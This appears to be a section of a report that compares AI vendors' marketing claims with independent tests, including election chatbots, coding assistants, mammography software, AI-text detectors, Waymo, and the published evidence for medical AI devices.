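Questions about voting rules should be easier to grade, because a registration deadline has one official answer that a tester can look up. The difficulty with the tests before the November 2026 midterms was establishing which product a voter would have been using.

Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a *Washington Post* investigation, that OpenAI and Anthropic had promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information. The companies had not promised a particular level of accuracy, and the chatbots could give wrong answers even with these partnerships in place. The reporters asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county and found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, presented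 local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

In a larger test, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question seven AI services about 63 close races. The testers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording is close to what people type. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports several error rates, which depend on which questions are included and what counts as an error.

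| Questions | What counts | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting logistics | A stated fact is wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Voting logistics | The answer could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
| All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting logistics, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. If each of the seven services contributed the same number of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% is therefore not a particularly good estimate for any one chatbot.

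As with the legal tools, refusals matter here because a service can lower its count of wrong answers by declining to respond, without telling the voter where to vote. When the testers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Other tests in 2026 produced figures that look inconsistent with these but may not be. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were "incomplete or outdated", a category that includes answers that contain nothing false. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) picked states partly because they had recently changed their election rules, and outdated answers are to be expected in such states. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent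 responses even as accuracy improved.

### The web page and the developer interface

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

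A developer interface lets other companies' software send questions directly to a model. The chatbot on the vendor's website runs on the same kind of model, but the vendor may add standing instructions, web searches and safeguards. Testers like the developer interface because a program can send it thousands of questions, while testing the website requires typing questions by hand or automating a browser. The objection to testing through the developer interface is reasonable in principle, since an auditor checking a claim about the public chatbot should test that chatbot.

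How much the nonprofit's reply settles depends on how many questions it repeated on the web. A tester would need about 500 answers from each interface to detect a drop in the error rate from 33% to 25% fairly reliably, but about 50 from each would usually be enough to detect a drop from 33% to ChatGPT's 10%. A modest check on the web could therefore rule out the interface as the explanation for most of Claude's poor showing, but only a large one could rule out a smaller effect. The most convincing evidence from either side would be published answers to the same questions, asked on the same days through both interfaces.

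The problem had already appeared in January 2024, when about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five AI models through developer interfaces and rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* cites a false answer from Meta's Llama 2, that Californians could vote by text message. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the public chatbots might give different answers, but pointed out that many other AI services depend on the same interfaces. An app built on Claude may well lack Anthropic's election safeguards, in which case the developer-interface results would apply to that app but possibly not to Anthropic's own chatbot.

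Some errors came from the sources the chatbots relied on. On October 20, 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted it had been making up its survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) found 869 answers that quoted its polls, mostly through websites that collect polls from many firms. Copilot accounted for 298 of these answers, ChatGPT for 258, Claude for 147 and Google's Gemini for 13. The order was different for voting rules, where Claude did worst. Major news organisations had carried the same polls, so a careful grader checking the answers against published information in early October would have marked them correct.

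Microsoft told NPR that it had since improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the "one in four" figure was out of date for Copilot within weeks.

### Two experiments on programmers

Vendors sell coding assistants mainly as a way to save time, as they do AI scribes. The two best-known experiments on whether coding assistants save time had opposite results.

The earlier study, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), came from the vendor and tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Two authors worked at GitHub, one at its owner, Microsoft, and one at MIT. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed 12 automatic tests. The pay ranged from $160 for finishing within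 half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. The comparison leaves out the 25 people who did not finish, 15 of whom had no Copilot. If those 25 were mostly slow, the comparison may understate the benefit.

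The experiment was sound within its limits, and the researchers were open about them. They did not measure code quality beyond the 12 tests, and they warned that results might differ on large projects where many people work together.

METR, a nonprofit better known for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, studied AI use on mature, popular software projects averaging more than a million lines of code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. If the tasks had not been listed first, a programmer using AI might have split the work into more pieces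 and appeared to get more done.

The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

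Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere the AI could read. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive because 16 people are too few to separate the causes.

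This result does not show that GitHub's was wrong, because METR studied different tools, people and work. Becker and colleagues argue that a simple web server is unlike most programming, and that the models had probably been trained on many similar programs. The 55.8% figure may be about right for a freelancer writing a small, standard program from scratch, but a company with a large old codebase had no reason to expect it.

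Participants in the two experiments also misjudged their own speed, but in opposite directions. GitHub's guessed that Copilot made them 35% more productive, well short of the measured effect, while METR's believed they had saved time when they had lost it. Buyers therefore can't apply a standard correction to users' estimates, and a vendor's survey of satisfied users is weak evidence of time saved or lost.

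### How the slowdown went out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025, a month after publishing the first. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR (2026) recruited 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In the table, a negative number means AI saved time.

| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | METR, returning programmers | METR, new programmers |
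| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | May–June 2022 | February–June 2025 | From August 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Programmers | 95 | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Work | One toy web server | Their own projects | Their own projects | Their own projects |
| Change in time with AI | −55.8% | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | −89% to −21% | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

In less than a year, the estimate for the returning programmers went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. Both new intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference. But METR thinks the new estimates understate the time saved, and its reasons are persuasive.

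Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

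Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 without. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the programmer submits only the eight tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving. The random assignment would still be fair, but it would cover only those eight tasks.

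Agents also made tasks harder to time, because a programmer may start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

The 19% slowdown for experienced programmers was measured with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its contemporaries, so people who still repeat the figure are describing older tools. The trial was careful and its result may well have been right, but Becker and colleagues warned in the paper that better models might soon reverse it. GitHub's figure is also old, as it describes a product before its general release in 2022. An audit of AI software should include a date as well as a version number, and the expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of frontier companies would make sense for coding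 tools too.

The newer evidence is more favourable to AI but less rigorous. In a survey published in May 2026 by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced programmer without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced work that would otherwise have taken more than 24 hours. This is hard to explain without a large speedup on those days, but the result depends on the AI models' estimates and comes from a project at a company that builds such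 tools.

METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials, so that fewer people drop out or hold back tasks. It could assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout, which would stop them from choosing tasks selectively, but the keenest AI users would be even less likely to sign up. Or it could set everyone the same task, as GitHub did in 2022. Nobody could then hold back the tasks where AI helps most, but the trial would again measure performance on a task the researchers had chosen.

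## Which vendor claims have held up under independent testing?

A breast-screening tool, a detector of AI-written text and a robotaxi service have unusually good records in independent testing. A claim that passes an outside test still needs as much checking as one that fails, because the testers may have asked an easier question than a buyer would, or the vendor may have taken the claim from the test's own results.

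### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical sells Transpara, software that estimates how likely a mammogram is to show cancer. A team led by researchers at Lund University tested it in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported or standard screening.

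Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images, but radiologists decided whom to recall for more tests. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so the assignment could not affect how staff took the images. The radiologists knew which group each examination came from.

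*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

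| | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

ScreenPoint Medical advertises a 29% increase in cancer detection and a 44% reduction in workload on its *Transpara Breast AI* website. Both figures are right. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 9% to 51%. Radiologists did 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without it, with almost the same number of false alarms.

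But ScreenPoint took these figures from the trial, so the trial can't serve as an independent test of them. It can better test the claims ScreenPoint made beforehand. Six weeks before the trial began, ScreenPoint Medical (2021) advertised that Transpara found up to 35% of interval cancers on earlier mammograms. In December 2024, *Transpara Announces New FDA Clearance at RSNA 2024* put the figure at up to 45%. Researchers can produce such numbers by running the software on the old mammograms of women who later developed cancer, as *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* did for 461 Swedish women.

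In the trial, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. A 45% reduction is outside that range, but ScreenPoint had said only that the software can find these cancers, and marking them on an image helps only if a radiologist acts on the mark. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose examinations Transpara put in its highest-risk category. The trial therefore narrowed the earlier claims, because much of what software can find on old images may not benefit patients in a working clinic.

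After the final results, ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in its headline. The arithmetic is correct, but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it passed narrowly, with the confidence interval's upper limit at 18% worse. ScreenPoint also wrote in a February 2025 press release that Transpara helps "reduce recall rates". In the trial, recalls were 8% more common with AI, with a confidence interval from 1% fewer to 17% more.

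Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If all 76 extra cancers in the table would otherwise have come to light within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Some of the gap may be chance. The rest consists of cancers that would have appeared later or never. Finding a cancer that would have appeared later may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have appeared leads to unnecessary treatment.

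Hernström and colleagues found some reassuring evidence on this. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, which rose from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help settle the matter, because earlier detection ought to leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

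The workload saving also depends on how many times a clinic now reads each mammogram. American radiologists usually read each one once, so the Swedish procedure, which averaged 1.15 readings per woman, would give them slightly more to read. ScreenPoint nevertheless cites the trial in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*. The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7.0. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024.

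MASAI was an independent test. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity paid for it, and the funders had no role in the design or analysis. ScreenPoint provided technical support, but the researchers declared no financial ties to the company.

### Pangram and the Chicago study

Workado used an accuracy figure for academic abstracts to sell an AI detector to marketers. A fairer test would cover the kinds of text that customers check. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on such text. Pangram performed best. Its maker had claimed 99% accuracy in the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024).

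The researchers collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, about half from novels. The rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four AI models then wrote passages to match. A detector gives each passage a score, and the table shows the errors when a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI. The last column gives the range across the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
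| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

With equal numbers of human and AI passages, Pangram's accuracy works out to about 99.0%, so the study confirmed the claim on these texts. Jabarian and Imas report even lower error rates, close to zero in both directions, when they chose the best threshold for each kind of text using the same passages they used to measure the errors. These thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A teacher or editor has no labelled texts for choosing a threshold, so the results at a fixed threshold are a better guide.

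Pangram's lead over GPTZero is also less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. At the 0.5 threshold, GPTZero missed fewer AI passages than Pangram did from three of the four models. Jabarian and Imas call Pangram the only detector that can keep false alarms to 0.5% and still catch AI text, and GPTZero did miss every AI passage under that limit. But that result depended on about five human passages. GPTZero had wrongly flagged about 14 where the limit allowed nine, and no threshold could remove the excess without also letting all the AI text through. With a limit of 1%, it missed at most 2.9% of AI passages.

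Pangram did well on harder material. On passages under 50 words, it flagged no more than 2.5% of the human texts of any kind as AI. Its highest miss rate on these passages was 22%, for news items by Claude Opus 4, which appears to be two passages out of nine. The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages for any model and kind of text, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

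The study meets the definition of an independent test. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest. A Google research programme partly funded the work. Google made one of the four models that generated the AI text, but none of the detectors.

### How rare are false accusations?

Pangram advertises a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, according to veryfineprint's *Scanning for Pangram errors*. The Chicago study found no such errors in 1,992 passages, but that is too few passages to confirm a rate that low. The result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 660.

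In later tests, Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) or on 495 in a test by Epoch AI. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found one error in 5,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. That makes one error in 7,687 texts across the four studies. Pooling them is crude because the texts and Pangram versions differ. The total is compatible with the advertised error rate and also with one seven times as high, though either would be very good.

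Users can still misread the figure. Veryfineprint, who runs a community for romance readers, took it to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. As with the X-ray software, the real chance depends on how common true cases are. If AI wrote ten of 10,000 manuscripts, Pangram would probably catch all ten and wrongly flag one of the others, so 1 in 11 flagged manuscripts would be human-written.

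People can also disagree about whether a detector makes a false accusation when it flags text that a person wrote and AI polished. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested research abstracts that had received only light AI editing. Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. Whether these flags are errors depends on the journal's or university's rules on such editing. Pangram and GPTZero also have a "mixed" label for partly AI-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on college essays from before ChatGPT. It found very few false alarms from either when only the "AI" label counted, but many more when "mixed" counted too.

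### Pangram against newer models

The claim about catching AI text has held up less well. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 version of Pangram on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram caught all 297 passages that the models wrote from a short, plain instruction. When the models first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, Pangram missed 30 of 297 passages, or 10%. The miss rate for scientific writing was 25%.

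Nakajima and Mizuno found a larger failure when they had 23 models rewrite published abstracts. The same version of Pangram missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The researchers' own detectors help explain why. One trained on output from Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer's immediate predecessor but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The new model's word choice differed sharply from that of its predecessors, so the patterns the detector had learned no longer applied.

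*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after humanizing, whereas Pangram missed 5% or less in the Chicago study. Humanizers may have improved, or they may work better on some texts than others.

These results narrow the 99% claim to undisguised text written from scratch by an AI model similar to those the detector was trained on. The limits matter because institutions act on the detector's results. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one category of submissions in 2026 and rejected 178 of them, or 18%, without review. The low false positive rate protects authors who used no AI, but the conference may have missed authors who used a newer model or a humanizer.

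### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says its cars have fewer crashes than human drivers. The result depends on which human drivers are chosen for comparison, because nobody can randomly assign trips across a city to robotaxis and people.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless trips up to January 2025 with human driving in the same areas, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag, or caused a suspected serious injury. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Even if the reduction were only 87%, the human rate would have to be overstated more than sevenfold to erase Waymo's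 advantage.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compares Waymo with human drivers using liability insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would have faced about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower. Compared with recent car models with modern safety features, they were 86% and 90% lower. Liability claims are useful evidence because people outside Waymo file them, but they leave out crashes for which nobody blames Waymo.

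Neither study was an independent test. Waymo employees wrote the first, and employees of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote the second. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts, because a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021 and the government publishes the reports. To calculate a crash rate, they also need the number of miles driven, which comes from Waymo. They then need a human crash rate for comparison, and estimating that rate involves the most judgement. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, for example, so a comparison that ignores this makes people look safer than they are.

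The studies also could not establish whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.3 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles. The injury claim has strong support for the places and roads where Waymo was driving, but that support comes mainly from Waymo and its partner.

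### What the three cases have in common

Each of these vendors made a claim specific enough to check with numbers, and at least some of the evidence about outcomes came from outside the company. Pathologists identified the cancers in Sweden, publication dates showed which texts people had written, and other road users filed the insurance claims against Waymo. The testers also compared the products with alternatives, such as standard screening, rival detectors or human drivers. DoNotPay, by contrast, compared its product with a lawyer but never tested the comparison.

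Three cases picked for their good results cannot show that claims with these features tend to be true. Some failed claims had the same features. IntelliVision's accuracy claim could be checked against NIST's tests, which also covered its rivals, and Workado advertised a precise figure for a task with known answers. The features may only make a claim easier to test, whether or not it is true.

Vendors could also cause a selection effect, because a company that expects to do well has more reason to cooperate with a trial or publish its mileage. Good products may therefore be more likely to get a good test. To separate these explanations, researchers could list vendors' claims before any independent testing, record which ones are specific and have an outside measure and a comparison group, then see which hold up.

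## How often do independent tests confirm vendor claims overall?

Nobody has measured how often AI vendors' claims hold up across the whole market, but the best-documented cases are easy to count. The table lists one main claim per product, with Epic's two sepsis models on separate lines.

| Product | Claim | Finding | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workado text detector | 98.3% accurate | 74.5% on non-academic text | Narrowed |
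| IntelliVision face recognition | Among the most accurate on the market | Outside the top 100 in government tests | Contradicted |
| Evolv weapon scanner | Detects all weapons | Reportedly missed a seven-inch knife | Contradicted |
| Cox "Active Listening" | Finds customers from overheard speech | No voice data, according to the FTC | Contradicted |
| Pieces record summaries | Under 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | No public test | Untestable |
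| Epic sepsis model, first version | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 on scores from before onset | Narrowed |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems | Confirmed |
| Nabla scribe | Makes physicians more efficient | 9.5% less time writing notes | Confirmed |
| Microsoft DAX scribe | 24% less time on notes | No clear effect across all visits | Narrowed |
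| Lexis+ AI | "100% hallucination-free" linked citations | 17% of answers hallucinated | Narrowed |
| Westlaw AI research tool | Hallucinations "nearly zero" | 33% of answers hallucinated | Contradicted |
| Transpara breast screening | Finds up to 45% of interval cancers | 12% fewer interval cancers, possibly by chance | Narrowed |
| Pangram text detector | 99% accurate | About 99% on plain AI text, far less on some newer models | Narrowed |

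The table has two confirmed claims, six narrowed, four contradicted and one untestable. Several of these verdicts are debatable. The Westlaw verdict depends on what customers take "hallucination" to mean, and the FTC cases rest on untested allegations. Nabla announced its claim after the trial that supports it, so the trial had little chance of contradicting it. Counting every claim would also change the totals, since IntelliVision alone made four.

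DoNotPay is missing because nobody compared its documents with a lawyer's. Waymo and GitHub Copilot are missing because their main evidence comes from the companies themselves. New York's hiring audits are also missing, since the impact ratios they report seldom correspond to anything the vendor claimed.

Independent tests confirmed vendor claims for two of the 13 products, or 15%. That figure isn't a reliable estimate for the whole market, because someone had a particular reason to test each of these products.

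### How the choice of products distorts the rate

The FTC investigates companies it suspects of deception. Academics tend to test products that are widely used, like Epic's, or whose advertised claims they doubt. Neither is likely to examine an obscure product that works as advertised.

Suppose vendors make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. Testers examine half of the false claims, because those look suspicious, and only 5% of the true ones. Now suppose instead vendors choose which products are tested and mostly volunteer their strong ones, so testers examine half of the true claims and 5% of the false ones.

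| | False claims | True claims | Share false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole market | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Tested, if testers pursue suspects | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Tested, if vendors volunteer strong products | 10 | 400 | 2% |

Every test in this example gives the right answer, but a reader of the published results would conclude in one case that most claims are false and in the other that almost none are. Testing more claims doesn't correct this if testers keep choosing them the same way.

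The size of the error depends only on how much more likely testers are to examine a false claim than a true one. In the market, the odds that a claim is false are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Testers who target suspicious claims are ten times as likely to examine a false claim as a true one, so the odds among tested claims are 0.25 × 10, or 2.5, matching the 100 to 40 in the table.

We can't work out the share of false claims in the market from the tested ones, because nobody knows how likely testers are to pick a false claim compared with a true one. Among the 12 real claims that outsiders could check, 4 failed outright, which gives odds of 4 to 8, or 0.5. If testers were ten times as likely to pick a false claim as a true one, about 5% of claims in the market would be false. If they were a tenth as likely, about 83% would be. The 13 cases are therefore compatible with either an honest industry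 or a thoroughly dishonest one.

### When vendors can decline

A vendor can refuse a test, as Thomson Reuters did at first. Eye screening offers a better-documented example, because the researchers recorded who declined.

For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 vendors to run their software on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The software is meant to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Eight vendors submitted their products within the 15 months allowed.

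The eight products caught between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed a referral. England's screening programme expects more than 85% from its human graders. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases. The false positive rate among people with no visible retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%, so the products differed far more in how much work they would save than in how much serious disease they would find.

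The results are good overall, but they leave out 17 vendors. Even if all eight tested products had met every standard, the share of all 25 that would meet them could be anywhere from 32% to 100%. A vendor's absence doesn't show that its product is bad, and some of the 17 may not have had the certification the study required. Researchers later compared four named products, including SELENA+, one of the missing products, on images from Tanzania, according to ICEH's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

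*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 American test of seven eye-screening systems from five companies. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and the results were worse than those the vendors had reported from their own evaluations. Such direct evidence about vendor claims across several products is rare. But the vendors that took part had asked for anonymity, so a clinic cannot tell which system missed about half of the cases.

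Cleland and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the London study, want future tests to admit only companies that agree to let researchers name them. They concede that this may discourage some companies from taking part, and they recommend publishing a list of every company invited, which would at least show readers how many results are missing.

### Imaging algorithms on unfamiliar data

A fairer sample starts from a list that wasn't compiled to find failures, such as every paper in a database that meets fixed criteria. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) used this approach to find 86 algorithms for diagnosing disease from medical images that their developers or others had tested on both internal data and data from elsewhere. On the outside data, 70 of the 86 (81%) did worse, including 42 (49%) whose scores, mostly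 measured as AUC, fell by at least 0.05 and 21 (24%) whose scores fell by at least 0.10.

By chance alone, about half of the algorithms would do a little worse on a second dataset, so the baseline for the 81% that did worse is 50%. The larger changes are more informative. The percentages in Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* imply that only four algorithms gained 0.05 or more, while 42 lost at least that much. A fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.85 means 50% more ranking mistakes.

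Even this sample may overrepresent algorithms that performed well. Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limitation, and researchers may be less inclined to publish results when an algorithm fails badly at a second hospital.

The 81% comes from published research algorithms, whether or not anyone ever sold them, so it doesn't measure how often vendors advertise falsely. Some loss of performance is also normal, because a developer's own test images usually come from the same hospitals and scanners as the training images. An advertisement is misleading when the vendor presents the internal figure as what a new customer should expect. A vendor that advertised "an AUC of 0.90 at the hospital where we built it" would be telling the truth even if the next hospital measured 0.80.

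Reviews that include commercial products show the same pattern, with exceptions. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled 44 studies of software that finds broken bones on CT scans. Sensitivity was 94% on internal test data and 85% on external data, while specificity barely differed. The commercial products had lower sensitivities still, between 68% and 80%. These figures come from different studies with different patients, so harder cases may explain part of the gap.

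*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) reports that the sensitivity of commercial systems for detecting bleeding in the brain fell by about 7.7 percentage points between controlled studies and real-world use. Research algorithms lost 6.6 points, so commercial systems were evidently no less affected.

The drop does not appear everywhere. For software for macular degeneration, another eye disease, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) found almost the same sensitivity in studies with external validation (91%) as in those without it (90%). In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), the main loss was in specificity, which fell by as much as 24%, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. A hospital buying imaging software should probably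 expect somewhat worse results than the developer's own, but it can't tell from these reviews whether the shortfall will be in missed cases or false alarms.

### How many products have any published evidence?

These comparisons cover only products that someone tested and wrote about. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 radiology products with a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. For 64 of them, it found no peer-reviewed evidence that the product worked.

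The latest update, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), covers 173 products on the market in March 2023. The share with no peer-reviewed paper had fallen to 34%, or about 59 products. Much of the improvement came from the 85 older products that were in both surveys, where the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. This implies that only about half of the 88 newly listed products had one, so hospitals are less likely to find published evidence for a new product.

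A single paper is also weak evidence of benefit, since it may show only that the software runs reliably. For 31% of the products, at least one paper examined something closer to a benefit, such as whether the software changed radiologists' judgements, patients' health or costs.

Vendors had also co-written or paid for many of the papers. The share of papers independent of the vendor was 49% in the first survey and 45% among those added in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2023, 34% of the 173 products had no papers, 39% had one to three, and 27% had more. The share of products without an independent paper must therefore be higher than 34%, and a rough estimate is nearly half, assuming independent papers were distributed at random. A product with two papers, for example, would have about a 30% chance that neither was independent. The true share is probably higher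 than this estimate, because outside researchers tend to study the same well-known products.

Reviewers have made similar counts for other groups of medical products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. Independent researchers conducted only 38% of the studies, and only 8% of the studies compared two or more products directly. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examines the public FDA documents on 691 devices. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025.

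| Products | Evidence the reviewers looked for | Share with none found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 eye-image products | A peer-reviewed paper | 19% |
| 173 European radiology products | A peer-reviewed paper | 34% |
| 691 FDA-cleared devices | Any details of a study in FDA documents | 47% |
| 1,357 FDA-authorised devices | A registered clinical trial | 97.5% |
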